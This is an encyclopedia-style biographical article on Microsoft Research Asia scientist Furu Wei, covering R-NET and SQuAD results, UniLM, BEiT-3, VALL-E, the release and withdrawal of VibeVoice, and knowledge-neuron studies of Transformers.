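# Furu Wei: career at Microsoft Research Asia and leadership of large-model research

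## From Wuhan University to chief scientist of Microsoft Research Asia

Furu Wei is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can analyse and produce human language, and on the large AI models that grew out of it. Wei is a Distinguished Scientist and Vice President at Microsoft Research and chief scientist of Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA), the laboratory Microsoft founded in Beijing in 1998. According to Microsoft Research's staff profile *Furu Wei*, Wei also leads MSRA's General Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) group in Beijing. Wei is also responsible for the laboratory's Singapore branch. Microsoft Research still listed Wei with the group under the same title in August 2026.

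The group mainly studies foundation models, which are large models trained on general data and then used as the base for many tasks. During this general training, called pre-training, a language model typically learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. Developers can then adapt it to a particular job with far less data. Most of these models use the Transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017, built from layers of attention and feed-forward networks. In attention, the model weighs other parts of its input when it computes the representation of one part, so the representation of a pronoun can draw on the noun it stands for.

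Wei's career began before the Transformer existed and before pre-training of this kind was common.

### Education and arrival at Microsoft

Wei received a bachelor's degree in computer science from Wuhan University in 2004 and a doctorate there in 2009. Wei spent much of the doctoral period in Hong Kong, working in the computing department of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) from January 2007 to June 2009. Innovators Under 35's *Furu Wei*, a profile accompanying an award from MIT Technology Review, describes Wei as a visiting scholar there. PolyU NLP's *Alumni and Former Members* lists Wei among the research associates and assistants of the university's NLP group. According to the profile, Wei began language research at PolyU.

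After the doctorate, Wei first worked as a staff researcher at IBM's research laboratory in Beijing, from July 2009 to November 2010. The award profile omits this job, but *Furu Wei*, a VideoLectures speaker biography from the IBM period, confirms it. Wei therefore joined MSRA in late 2010 at the earliest. The award profile gives Wei eight years at MSRA by the time of a January 2018 test result, but that would mean starting in early 2010, while still at IBM, so just over seven years is the better figure.

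At MSRA, Wei joined the Natural Language Computing group under Ming Zhou. According to *Dr. Ming Zhou*, a biography published by Langboat, the company Zhou later founded, Zhou built one of China's earliest Chinese-English translation systems as a doctoral student, joined MSRA in 1999 and led its language research for more than twenty years. The group's research went into machine translation, writing aids for Office and the engines behind XiaoIce, a social chatbot with a large following in China. Innovators Under 35 reports that Wei's own findings were used in XiaoIce, Office, the Bing search engine and Microsoft Cognitive Services.

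One early line of work dealt with sentiment in tweets. NLP systems of the time commonly represented each word by an embedding, a list of numbers learned so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. "Good" and "bad" appear in much the same sentences, so their embeddings end up close together, which makes it harder to judge sentiment from them. In 2014 Duyu Tang, Wei, Zhou and others published a method that also trained the embeddings on the positive or negative tone of the whole tweet. They took the tone from emoticons that users had typed, so they didn't have to label millions of tweets by hand. Langboat counts this paper among the group's influential work on social media. Companies could use such methods to follow what people write about their products and brands.

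### R-NET and the Stanford reading test

Wei became more widely known for R-NET, a system that answers questions about a passage of text. The group built it around the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues released in June 2016 with the paper *SQuAD*. (The award profile mistakenly dates the launch to 2018, the year of R-NET's best-known score.) Crowd workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is an unbroken stretch of words from the passage, so a system has to find the right words but doesn't have to compose a reply. In one example, the passage recounts how the inventor Nikola Tesla asked the financier J. P. Morgan for more money. A crowd worker asked what Tesla had blamed for the loss of the first sum, and the answer is "Panic of 1901".

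Wang, Yang and colleagues (2017) presented the design in *Gated Self-Matching Networks for Reading Comprehension and Question Answering* at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wenhui Wang of Peking University did the work during an internship at Microsoft and shares equal credit with Nan Yang of MSRA. Wei is the third of five authors and Zhou the last. A longer technical report, *R-NET* (2017), credits the group instead of individual authors and lists Wei and Zhou as contacts for MSRA's reading research. That listing is consistent with the magazine's statement that Wei led the R-NET research, but the order of names on the conference paper suggests that Wang and Yang did most of the design work.

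R-NET first turns each word of the question and the passage into a vector, a list of numbers built from both the whole word and its letters. The letters help with rare words. Recurrent networks then process both texts one word at a time, keeping a running summary as they go. R-NET runs these networks in both directions, so each word's vector reflects the words before and after it.

Next the system relates the passage to the question. For a passage word with vector p, it computes a score s for each word of the question. The score depends on the two words and on the running summary of the passage so far. R-NET converts the scores into weights that add up to one,

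a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j),

and uses them to form a weighted sum of the question's word vectors, c = Σ_i a_i q_i. The vector c is a summary of the question tailored to that one passage word. Earlier systems already did this much. Wang and colleagues added a gate:

g = sigmoid(W [p, c]).

Here [p, c] is the two vectors joined end to end, and W is a matrix of learned weights. The sigmoid function keeps each entry of g between 0 and 1, and R-NET multiplies [p, c] by g entry by entry before passing the result on. Values near 0 remove most of the information, and values near 1 keep most of it. R-NET uses this gate because most of a passage is irrelevant to any given question.

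In theory a recurrent network can carry information across a whole passage, but in practice it loses information over distance, so the vector for a possible answer may contain nothing about a clue several sentences away. To address this, the group added self-matching attention, which repeats the attention step within the passage. R-NET compares each passage word with every word of the same passage and adds a weighted sum of the whole, again through a gate. The Transformer paper, which appeared about a month after the technical report, took attention within a text much further, using it to replace the recurrent networks that R-NET kept at every stage.

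The last layer picks the answer by computing a probability for each position in the passage. It takes the most probable position as the start of the answer, updates its internal state, and does the same for the end. Training raises the probabilities of the correct start and end positions.

Wang and colleagues measured what each part contributed by removing it and testing the model on the development set, the part of SQuAD set aside for checking models. The complete model gave exactly the right words for 71.1% of questions. The figure fell to 67.6% without self-matching, 67.9% without the gate, and 65.4% without either. The model did well on "when" and "who" questions and poorly on "why" questions, whose answers take many forms. Its scores also dropped as the correct answers grew longer.

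The technical report also describes what failed. The group tried adding grammatical information in three ways, none of which helped. It trained a model to write extra questions about Wikipedia, but the questions were not good enough to improve the results. Adding modules for multi-step inference did not help either. The group suspected that questions requiring such inference were too complex to learn from SQuAD, which marks the right answer but not the reasoning that leads to it. This failure affects how R-NET's later record can be interpreted.

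SQuAD has two measures, exact match and F1. Exact match is the percentage of answers that agree word for word with one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for overlap and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's words that belong to the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the system found). If a system answers "Panic" where the reference has "Panic of 1901", its exact match score is 0 and its F1 score is 0.5. Stanford kept the test questions hidden, and teams had to submit their models to get a score.

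| Entry | Date | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-NET, single model | February 2017 | 71.3 | 79.7 |
| R-NET, 20 models combined | February 2017 | 75.9 | 82.9 |
| R-NET, 18 models combined | March 2017 | 76.9 | 84.0 |
| R-NET, later version | 3 January 2018 | 82.650 | 88.5 |
| Alibaba's SLQA+, several models combined | 5 January 2018 | 82.440 | 88.6 |
| Human baseline, as given in February 2017 | | 77.0 | 86.8 |
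| Human baseline, as given from May 2017 | | 82.304 | 91.2 |

On 15 January 2018 Microsoft Research announced that its model of 3 January was the first to pass the human exact-match score. It beat that score by about a third of a percentage point, or roughly one question in 300. The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba also claimed to be first, and Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) led with that claim and mentioned Microsoft's score further down. Microsoft had submitted its model two days before Alibaba. Alibaba's researchers Wang, Yan and Wu (2018) were more modest in *Multi-Granularity Hierarchical Attention Fusion Networks for Reading Comprehension and Question Answering*, placing their system "among the first" to pass the human score.

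The headline overstated what either company had shown. Both systems still scored almost three points below people on F1. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives the human score as 91.221. Exact match favors a machine that has learned from tens of thousands of examples where crowd workers tend to begin and end an answer. A person who understands the passage but includes one extra word gets no credit.

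The human score was itself an unreliable benchmark. Between February and May 2017, the exact-match score the group reported for people rose from 77.0 to 82.3. By the older figure, R-NET had nearly matched people in March 2017, ten months before anyone announced such a result. *SQuAD* put human F1 at 0.905 on one portion of the data, whereas *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, put it at 0.807 using a different method. When two estimates of human ability differ by ten points, a lead of a third of a point is hard to take seriously. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised a more basic objection in an Associated Press report, *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018): people decide which answers on this test are correct, so a machine can match them but cannot really do better.

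Jia and Liang (2017) also found good evidence that systems of this type relied on surface cues. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, they inserted into each passage an automatically generated sentence that was meant to distract a computer but did not change the right answer or mislead human readers. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%. When the researchers also allowed ungrammatical strings of words, the average for four models fell to 7%. R-NET was not one of the sixteen, so the result applies to it only indirectly, through the attention methods it shared with many of them.

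R-NET's mistakes also support this conclusion. The Associated Press reported one on a question about which Carolina Panthers player had the most interceptions in the 2015 American football season. The passage gave totals for two players, seven and four, and Microsoft's system chose the player with four. Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft's AI research division said that the question needed only very simple reasoning, which the machine could not do. Kevin Scott, then the company's chief technology officer, praised the Beijing team but said that computers were still a long way from reading general text as people do. Zhou also called the result only a start.

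The January result is best read as an engineering success on a narrow task, because exact match had risen by almost six points in ten months. MSRA's language researchers later moved on to a harder format. Microsoft Research's *Machine Reading Systems Are Becoming More Conversational* reports that the MSRA group and a Microsoft team in Redmond took the lead on CoQA, another Stanford test, in which the questions form a conversation and depend on one another. Microsoft claimed human parity on that test as well.

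### Succession, titles and honours

Zhou left MSRA at the end of 2020 and founded Langboat, a language-model company, the following year. Wei now heads the group that Zhou used to lead. Microsoft Research's *General Artificial Intelligence* describes the GenAI group as the former Natural Language Computing group but does not say when it was renamed, and Langboat's biography of Zhou does not mention a successor. Wei therefore probably took over around the turn of 2021, and the group was probably renamed later. Its remit has expanded beyond language to include speech, AI agents and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

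Wei was previously a partner research manager and had been promoted by December 2025, when Microsoft Research already listed the current title. Wei also supervises doctoral students part-time at Xi'an Jiaotong University and the University of Science and Technology of China, and co-directs a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong that Microsoft runs with China's Ministry of Education.

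Three of the honours went to Wei personally. MIT Technology Review named Wei to its 2017 Innovators Under 35 list for China for contributions to NLP. The text of its profile of Wei must have been written after the award, since it opens with the SQuAD score of January 2018. Wei received a newcomer's prize for technology in a Chinese ranking of "AI heroes" in 2018 and was named a Beijing Model Worker, a civic honour, in 2020.

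The other awards went to teams. *XiaoIce Band*, about a system that composes and arranges pop songs, won best student paper at KDD 2018, a leading conference on data mining. Wei was the eighth of its ten authors. In 2019, the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen gave one of its technology awards to MSRA's work on unified language pre-training and machine reading, which included UniLM, the group's first widely known pre-trained model. Langboat lists this award as an achievement of Zhou's leadership. Both Zhou and Wei have a fair claim to it, Zhou as head of the group at the time and Wei as a senior researcher on both subjects. A team paper won a runner-up prize for outstanding paper at the AI conference AAAI in 2021, and the document-reading model LayoutLM won a Frontiers of Science Award in 2024.

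By 2026 Wei had published more than 200 papers, which other researchers had cited over 80,000 times. Wei's h-index was 130, meaning that 130 of the papers had at least 130 citations each. Every co-author gets full credit for each citation in these figures, whether they wrote the code, supervised the project or ran the group. Because Wei has led a large team for years, the figures are a better measure of the reach of the team's work than of Wei's own contribution to it.

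## UniLM and the open-source model repository

In 2019 Wei and several colleagues published UniLM, a single model that could both analyse and write text. The paper's first author was Li Dong, who has worked with Wei since 2012, apart from a break for a doctorate.

*“论文奖项高产户”董力的自我修养* (2021), Microsoft Research's Chinese-language profile of Dong, describes Dong's early work with Wei. Dong came to MSRA as an intern in the final year of college and stayed for three years, with Wei as mentor. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had just brought a breakthrough in speech recognition at Microsoft. Wei noticed the shift early and urged Dong to build a deep-learning library, the basic software for defining and training such networks, from scratch. The two then applied deep learning to question answering, dialogue and sentiment analysis.

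Dong left for the University of Edinburgh to do a doctorate on semantic parsing, which turns ordinary sentences into formal instructions that a computer can carry out. The thesis was a runner-up for the first dissertation award of the AI societies AAAI and ACM SIGAI. Dong returned to the group as a researcher in 2018 and turned to large pre-trained models. In the profile, Dong advises researchers not to fear failure, because someone whose projects all succeed may be playing it safe.

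### One network, three masks

Two Transformer models from 2018 shaped the work that followed. OpenAI's GPT read text from left to right and predicted each next word, which suits writing. Google's BERT predicted hidden words from the words on both sides, which suits analysis, since a word's meaning often depends on what follows it. But BERT was hard to use for writing because the words to the right don't exist yet. In *Unified Language Model Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding and Generation*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained one network for both analysis and writing. Dong, Nan Yang, Wenhui Wang and Wei share equal credit for the paper, and Wei is its contact person. Yang and Wang had been R-NET's lead authors.

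UniLM learns from fill-in-the-blank exercises. The training program hides about 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), usually by putting a blank symbol in their place, and the network has to recover them. The exercises differ only in which other tokens the network may use. A mask, a table of numbers added inside the attention step, sets that limit:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V.

QKᵀ holds a score for how relevant the second token in each pair is to the first, and √d is a scaling factor. The softmax converts these scores into weights, as it did in R-NET. V holds the information that the tokens pass on. M is the mask. An entry of 0 leaves a pair's score unchanged, and an entry of −∞ makes its weight exactly zero, so the first token receives nothing directly from the second.

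For bidirectional training, as in BERT, M is zero everywhere. For left-to-right training, as in GPT, M is −∞ wherever the second token comes later in the text. (UniLM also trained on the mirror image, right to left.) The sequence-to-sequence mask combines the two. It applies to a pair of texts, a source such as an article and a target such as its summary. With two source tokens, s1 and s2, and two target tokens, t1 and t2, and leaving out the markers that separate the texts, it looks like this:

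| Token being computed | s1 | s2 | t1 | t2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| s2 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| t1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| t2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top two rows, source tokens can draw on each other in both directions but not on the target. In the bottom two, each target token can draw on the whole source and on the target tokens up to and including itself. The last 0 in the table lets t2 draw on itself, but this doesn't reveal the answer, because a blank usually replaces t2 when it is the token to recover.

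Each training batch used the bidirectional mask a third of the time, the sequence-to-sequence mask a third of the time, and each of the two one-way masks a sixth of the time. The team trained the same 340 million weights with all four masks. They started from BERT's trained weights and continued for about 770,000 steps on Wikipedia and a collection of books, which would take roughly three weeks on eight graphics processors at the speed they report. They then adapted the model to each task using the mask that suited it, such as the bidirectional mask for classifying a sentence or the sequence-to-sequence mask for summarising an article. They also sometimes hid the marker that ends a text, so that the model learned when to stop writing.

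The main results from 2019 follow. ROUGE, BLEU and NIST measure how much a machine's wording overlaps with human-written text.

| Task | Measure | Earlier system | UniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news articles (CNN/DailyMail) | ROUGE-L | 38.47 | 40.51 |
| Summarising news text (Gigaword) | ROUGE-L | 34.89 | 35.75 |
| Writing answers in a conversation (CoQA) | F1 | 45.4 | 82.5 |
| Writing a question to fit an answer (SQuAD) | BLEU-4 | 18.37 | 22.12 |
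| Replying in a chat, using a web document (DSTC7) | NIST-4 | 2.523 | 2.669 |
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuAD 2.0) | Exact match | 78.9 (BERT) | 80.5 |

On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, UniLM roughly equalled BERT. This supported the main claim, that the network had learned to write without losing its ability to analyse. UniLM had BERT's training plus its own, so a lead over BERT of a point or two could come from the extra training alone. Dong and colleagues left for future work the experiments that would have separated the benefit of mixing several masks from the benefit of more training. In the chat test, UniLM's NIST score was slightly above the 2.650 of human replies, but NIST measures word overlap, which is a poor guide to the quality of conversation.

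The UniLM team improved a reading-comprehension model by training it on machine-generated questions, which the R-NET team had tried without success. UniLM generated questions for about nine million training examples, and the team altered four million of these so that the passage no longer contained an answer. Training on them raised the model's exact-match score on SQuAD 2.0 from 80.5 to 84.7. Continuing the fill-in-the-blank exercise during this training accounted for 2.3 points of the gain.

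A successor followed within a year. *UniLMv2* (2020) combined the bidirectional and sequence-to-sequence exercises in one pass through the network, which saved repeated computation.

The field then moved toward decoder-only models, the line that runs from GPT to today's chatbots. These models use only the left-to-right mask, which had taken up a sixth of UniLM's training. They treat the source and the answer as one continuous text and predict every next token. Source tokens can't use information from later tokens, which is a real disadvantage for analyzing text. But the model learns from predicting every token in the training data, whereas UniLM learned only from predicting the hidden ones, and there is no need to mark where a source ends and a target begins. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a large enough decoder-only model could take on many tasks from instructions or examples in its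 prompt, whereas UniLM needed separate training for each. Using one set of weights for both reading and writing, as UniLM aimed to do, became the norm without its switching between masks. Wei's group also adopted the decoder-only approach in its later speech models.

### Pages, pictures and voices

The fill-in-the-blank exercise doesn't require plain text. Over the next few years the group applied it, and later next-token prediction, to scanned documents, images and sound.

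Scanned invoices were the easiest step, since most of their content is already words. But plain text loses each word's position on the page, which matters because a number beside "Total" means something different from a number beside "Date". *LayoutLM* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) added a vector computed from each word's page coordinates to the word's own vector. During training, words were hidden but their coordinates were kept, so the network had to use location to predict the missing words. The best score for understanding forms rose from 70.72 to 79.27. On receipts, where earlier systems already scored 94.02, the gain was little more than a point.

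Images have no words to hide during training, so the group's BEiT model cuts a picture into small patches and uses a separately trained tokenizer to assign each patch a code from a fixed list. The network then learns to predict the codes of hidden patches. *Image as a Foreign Language* (2022) extended this method to BEiT-3, which trains on images, texts and captioned images. Huanqiu's *通用多模态基础模型BEiT-3*, a Chinese account of the project, describes a network in which words and patches share the attention step, where the model can connect a phrase with part of a picture. They then pass through separate feed-forward networks, one for vision and one for language, and three of the forty layers have another for the two combined. The whole model has 1.9 billion weights.

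BEiT-3 achieved the best results of its time on tasks as different as outlining objects, answering questions about pictures and writing captions. Wei told Huanqiu that the whole BEiT series was based on the idea that an image can also count as a "language". The results support training models this way, but BEiT-3's separate networks for vision and language suggest that the two kinds of data still benefit from different treatment.

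Next, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced VALL-E, which reads text aloud in a person's voice, given a three-second recording of that person. Wei is the last of the paper's thirteen authors. VALL-E relies on an existing audio compressor, EnCodec, which turns each second of sound into 75 frames of eight codes each. The first code in a frame carries the broad properties of the sound, including much of the speaker's identity, and each later code adds detail that the earlier ones left out.

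VALL-E generates the codes in two stages. Given the phonemes of the text (its units of sound), x, and the codes of the voice sample, v, it computes

p(c | x, v) = p(c₁ | x, v₁) × p(c₂ | c₁, x, v) × … × p(c₈ | c₁, …, c₇, x, v),

where c₁ is the sequence of first codes for the whole utterance, c₂ the sequence of second codes, and so on, and v₁ is the first codes of the sample. A decoder-only Transformer writes c₁ one frame at a time, continuing from the sample as a text model continues from a prompt. This lets the length of the speech follow the speaker's pace. A second network fills in the other seven sequences, each in a single step. EnCodec then turns the codes back into sound. The model's weights don't change for a new speaker.

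The team trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks with about 7,000 speakers, while the systems it aimed to replace had used at most 600 hours. Listeners rated how closely its speech resembled the original speaker at 4.38 out of 5. The best earlier system, YourTTS, got 3.45, and real recordings of the same people got 4.5. Only six listeners gave these ratings, on forty samples. On a second dataset with more varied accents, VALL-E scored only slightly higher than YourTTS, at 3.81 against 3.70, while real recordings got 4.29. VALL-E also sometimes skipped or repeated words.

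### The unilm repository

The group releases most of this work through one public GitHub repository. Ecosyste.ms' open-source index entry, *Large-scale Self-supervised Pre-training Across Tasks, Languages, and Modalities*, dates the repository to 23 July 2019, two months after the UniLM paper. The repository, which names Wei as the contact, kept the name unilm as it grew to cover translation, text search, document reading, vision and speech. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the code if they keep the copyright notice.

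By late March 2025, nearly 21,000 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked) the repository, and it had 2,612 forks, or personal copies for further work. Stars measure attention more than use. A better sign of use is that Hugging Face, which runs the main library of ready-made Transformer models, added BEiT, LayoutLM's later versions, and TrOCR, a model that reads printed and handwritten text. Programmers could then load these models with a few lines of code.

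The repository is partly a catalogue, so a model listed in it may not be available. The entry for Kosmos-1, an early model for images and text, links only to its paper. The BEiT-3 paper came out in August 2022, and the trained weights followed in March 2023. The news list labels releases of weights "Model Release". VALL-E's entry, from January 2023, doesn't have that label and links to recorded demonstrations.

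There is less evidence about products. Microsoft Research wrote in its profile of Dong that UniLM and its multilingual relative InfoXLM supported the company's language applications, but didn't name any. InfoXLM was also part of Microsoft's Turing family of in-house models as T-ULRv2, and under that name it led a public multilingual benchmark in October 2020. The Turing team was also a partner on BEiT-3. The repository's news list includes a Microsoft Translator announcement about translation between 10,000 language pairs, so Translator is the named product most likely to have used the group's multilingual models. These links show that the work reached Microsoft's product-facing model teams, but not how much any product depends on it.

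### What the group held back

Unlike most models in the repository, VALL-E could be useful to criminals because it can copy a voice from three seconds of audio. In the VALL-E paper, Wang and colleagues warned that people could use it to fool voice identification or impersonate a particular speaker, and suggested building a detector for synthetic speech. In an ethics statement on the project's overview page, *VALL-E Family*, Microsoft added that any version for real-world speakers should include a way to confirm that they consent.

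TechRadar's *Microsoft has a new text-to-speech AI tool to wow and annoy us* reported at the time that Microsoft had not shared the code for the first VALL-E, and took this as a sign that the company was still considering the risks. Microsoft did not announce a formal decision to withhold the model. The GenAI group now lists VALL-E among work it has "published and open sourced", but it is only clear that VALL-E was published.

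Microsoft claimed human parity for VALL-E 2, a 2024 successor to VALL-E, because it scored better than real recordings on two datasets. The company called it "purely a research project" on the VALL-E 2 page of its *VALL-E Family* and wrote that it had no plans to put it in a product or widen public access. Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* reported this as a refusal to release the model because of the risk of misuse, and noted that OpenAI had restricted its own voice technology in a similar way. Microsoft's wording rules out a later release less firmly than the headline did.

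A year later the group released a powerful speech model after all. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates long conversations such as podcasts, with up to four speakers and 90 minutes of audio. Dong and Wenhui Wang are among its core contributors, and Wei is again the contact person. The main obstacle was length. At VALL-E's rate of 75 frames a second, 90 minutes of audio takes 405,000 frames. VibeVoice uses 7.5 frames a second, so the same 90 minutes takes 40,500, which fits within the roughly 65,000 tokens its language model can handle at once.

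Each frame is a vector of continuous numbers instead of a set of codes. The language model, which the group took from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, takes the voice samples and the script as input. For every frame, it passes its internal state to a small diffusion network, which turns random noise into the next piece of sound in ten steps. Twenty-four listeners gave the larger version, whose language model has seven billion weights, an average of 3.76 out of 5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro speech preview got 3.66 and ElevenLabs' v3 alpha got 3.40. Peng and colleagues wrote that their models beat all the others, but the smaller version averaged 3.54, below Google's. The larger version's lead of a tenth of a point over Google's system is weak evidence that it is better, because the test used only eight scripts and Google's system had to use its own stock voices.

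The report warned of deepfakes and advised against commercial use without further testing. According to *VibeVoice 1.5B*, Microsoft's documentation for the smaller version, the company also added a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark to the output, and logged requests to look for abuse. These measures don't check whether the owner of a voice has agreed to its use, and they are weaker in an open release because people who run the software on their own machines can alter it and don't have to send their requests to Microsoft.

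Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 and withdrew the code within two weeks. In a notice dated 5 September on the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025), the company said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not describe those uses. In December Microsoft was still saying in the notice that it had disabled the repository until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible". By May 2026 it had reworded the notice to say only that it had removed the text-to-speech code. The ICLR 2026 conference nonetheless chose the VibeVoice paper for an oral presentation.

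The withdrawal was only partial. In July 2026 Microsoft still offered the smaller model's weights in its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face. The larger and better model was no longer in that collection, but it was available from a different Hugging Face account as *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, with instructions for running it.

Later VibeVoice releases carried less risk of impersonation. VibeVoice-Realtime, from December 2025, is a small model that starts producing speech about 300 milliseconds after it receives text, in voices that Microsoft supplies. VibeVoice-ASR, from January 2026, transcribes up to an hour of speech and records who spoke and when. In *VibeVoice-ASR-BitNet Technical Report*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) compressed it with the group's BitNet method to run on ordinary processors. Dong and Wei are the report's last two authors.

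There is a good case for releasing models of this kind. Outsiders can check a company's claims, which matters when the evidence is a listening test with 24 people. Researchers without a large budget can build on the work, as many did with LayoutLM, and developers of fake-speech detectors need realistic samples to train them on. Peng and colleagues also pointed out that most rival systems for long conversations were closed or unreliable. But the harm from a voice copier falls largely on people who never chose to use it, such as a parent who gets a call in their child's cloned voice.

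The timing of safeguards matters more here than the general merits of openness. Microsoft withheld VALL-E's weights, but the paper explained the method in detail, and outside programmers soon wrote their own versions. They still had to find the data and computing power to train one. Anyone who downloaded VibeVoice's weights in the first days, however, got a finished model that Microsoft could not take back. The group had described the danger in its own report before the release, so August 2025 was the time to require proof of consent or to release only fixed voices, as it later did with Realtime.

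## Studies of how Transformers store facts and learn from examples

Wei's group also studied what happens inside a Transformer when it makes a prediction. Two of these studies drew detailed rebuttals. In the first, from 2021, the team traced individual facts to a handful of units in the network, which it called knowledge neurons. The second, from 2022, was about in-context learning, a model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. The team argued that this ability is a hidden form of training.

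Both papers came from a collaboration with Peking University. Their first author, Damai Dai, was a doctoral student there and worked on them as an intern at Microsoft Research. Li Dong and Dai's supervisor, Zhifang Sui, are co-authors of both. Sui received a doctorate from the university in 1998 and is now a professor in its Institute of Computational Linguistics, according to Peking University's *Sui, Zhifang*. Wei is the last author of both, a position that in this field often goes to a senior researcher who oversaw the work.

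Dai received the doctorate in 2024 and went to DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open language models. KrASIA's *Fresh faces bold results DeepSeek's rise in AI* cites Dai as an example of the company's preference for young researchers, and Tech Buzz China (2026) reported that Dai was still there in June 2026. NLPExplorer's *Zhifang Sui* lists a 2024 conference paper on DeepSeek's model design with Dai as first author, so Dai was probably working with the company by graduation.

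### Scoring the links between words

The method in the 2021 study came from an earlier project on attention, led by Yaru Hao of Beihang University, another Microsoft intern. Wei is the third of four authors on that project's paper, which earned the group its runner-up prize at AAAI 2021.

Each layer of a Transformer runs several attention steps, called heads, in parallel. The smaller version of BERT has twelve layers of twelve heads. In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) found that a large attention weight between two words often doesn't mean the link matters to the result. For example, the marker that separates two sentences received large weights but contributed little to the prediction.

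Their alternative was to scale all the attention weights A in a layer from zero up to their actual values and record how the model's output F responds along the way:

Attr(A) = A × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A dα,

where the multiplication is entry by entry. At α = 0 no token in the layer draws on any other, and at α = 1 the layer works normally. The derivative shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each link. Summing it along the whole path catches links that a single measurement at the end would miss, because a probability already close to 1 hardly moves even if the link is what brought it there. In practice the team added up 20 steps.

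Removing heads showed that the scores were useful. Accuracy fell sharply when the team cut the two highest-scoring heads from every layer, but a model with only two heads left in each layer could still perform well. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, BERT was still about 60% accurate with a tenth of its heads. When an established method was used to choose the heads instead, accuracy was about 40%, not far above the one-third expected from guessing. The gap between the two methods was smaller when fewer heads were removed.

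The team also used the scores to find a weakness in BERT. When they inserted a high-scoring word pattern into the first sentence of MNLI pairs, accuracy on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first fell from 82.87% to 0.8%. Like Jia and Liang's results from adding distracting sentences to SQuAD passages, this drop is good evidence that the model relied on surface cues.

### A few neurons per fact

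Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, moved the same kind of scoring from attention to the feed-forward layers. Hao is also one of the paper's six authors. After attention has passed information between tokens, a feed-forward network processes each token's vector h on its own:

FFN(h) = gelu(h W₁) W₂.

The first multiplication compares h with every column of W₁ and produces one number per column. The gelu function then pushes negative numbers towards zero, and the results are the activations of the layer's neurons. The second multiplication weights each neuron's row of W₂ by its activation and adds up the rows.

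Attention compares a token with a set of keys and adds up the matching values. Because feed-forward layers work in much the same way, Geva and colleagues proposed in 2020 that they act as memories, with the columns of W₁ as keys and the rows of W₂ as the stored content. Dai and colleagues later suggested that some of this content is factual.

They gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. The model has 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each of its twelve layers, or almost 37,000 in all. For a neuron w with actual activation w̄, the score is

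Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα.

Here P(αw̄) is the probability of the correct answer, "Dublin", when the neuron is set to a fraction α of its actual activation. The formula holds everything else fixed, so the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0). The score is therefore how much the probability of "Dublin" would fall if the neuron were switched off.

A neuron could score well because of a sentence's wording instead of its content. To filter these out, the team tested several wordings of each fact and kept only neurons that scored highly across most of them. The sentences came from ParaRel, a dataset whose templates produced 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts across 34 relations, such as "capital of" and "place of birth".

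On average, the method found 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The team adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average fell between two and five, so this figure partly reflects that choice. The overlaps between facts are more informative. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts about different relations. A baseline method that picked the most active neurons gave overlaps of 2.85 and 1.92, so it was mostly finding neurons that are active whatever the sentence.

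The team then changed the neurons' activations and measured the average effect on the probability of the right answer, relative to its original level:

| Change | Knowledge neurons | Baseline neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Activation set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Activation doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The result in the first row is partly built into the method, which selects neurons because switching them off lowers the probability of the correct answer. Doubling their activations is a fairer test, since it takes the neurons beyond the range used to select them. The team also measured the neurons' activation on sentences from the Bing search engine. The average was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on those that mentioned only the first part.

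Dai and colleagues then tried replacing one answer with another, using ten facts per relation. In the W₂ row of each knowledge neuron, they subtracted the old answer's word vector and added eight times the new one's. The old answer stopped being BERT's first choice in 48.5% of cases, including the 34.4% in which the new answer became the first choice. The same edit to random neurons never made the new answer the first choice.

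They also tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the rows of the twenty neurons that came up most often for each one. They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as a model assigns less probability to the correct words.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 4.2% |
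| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | 10.1% |

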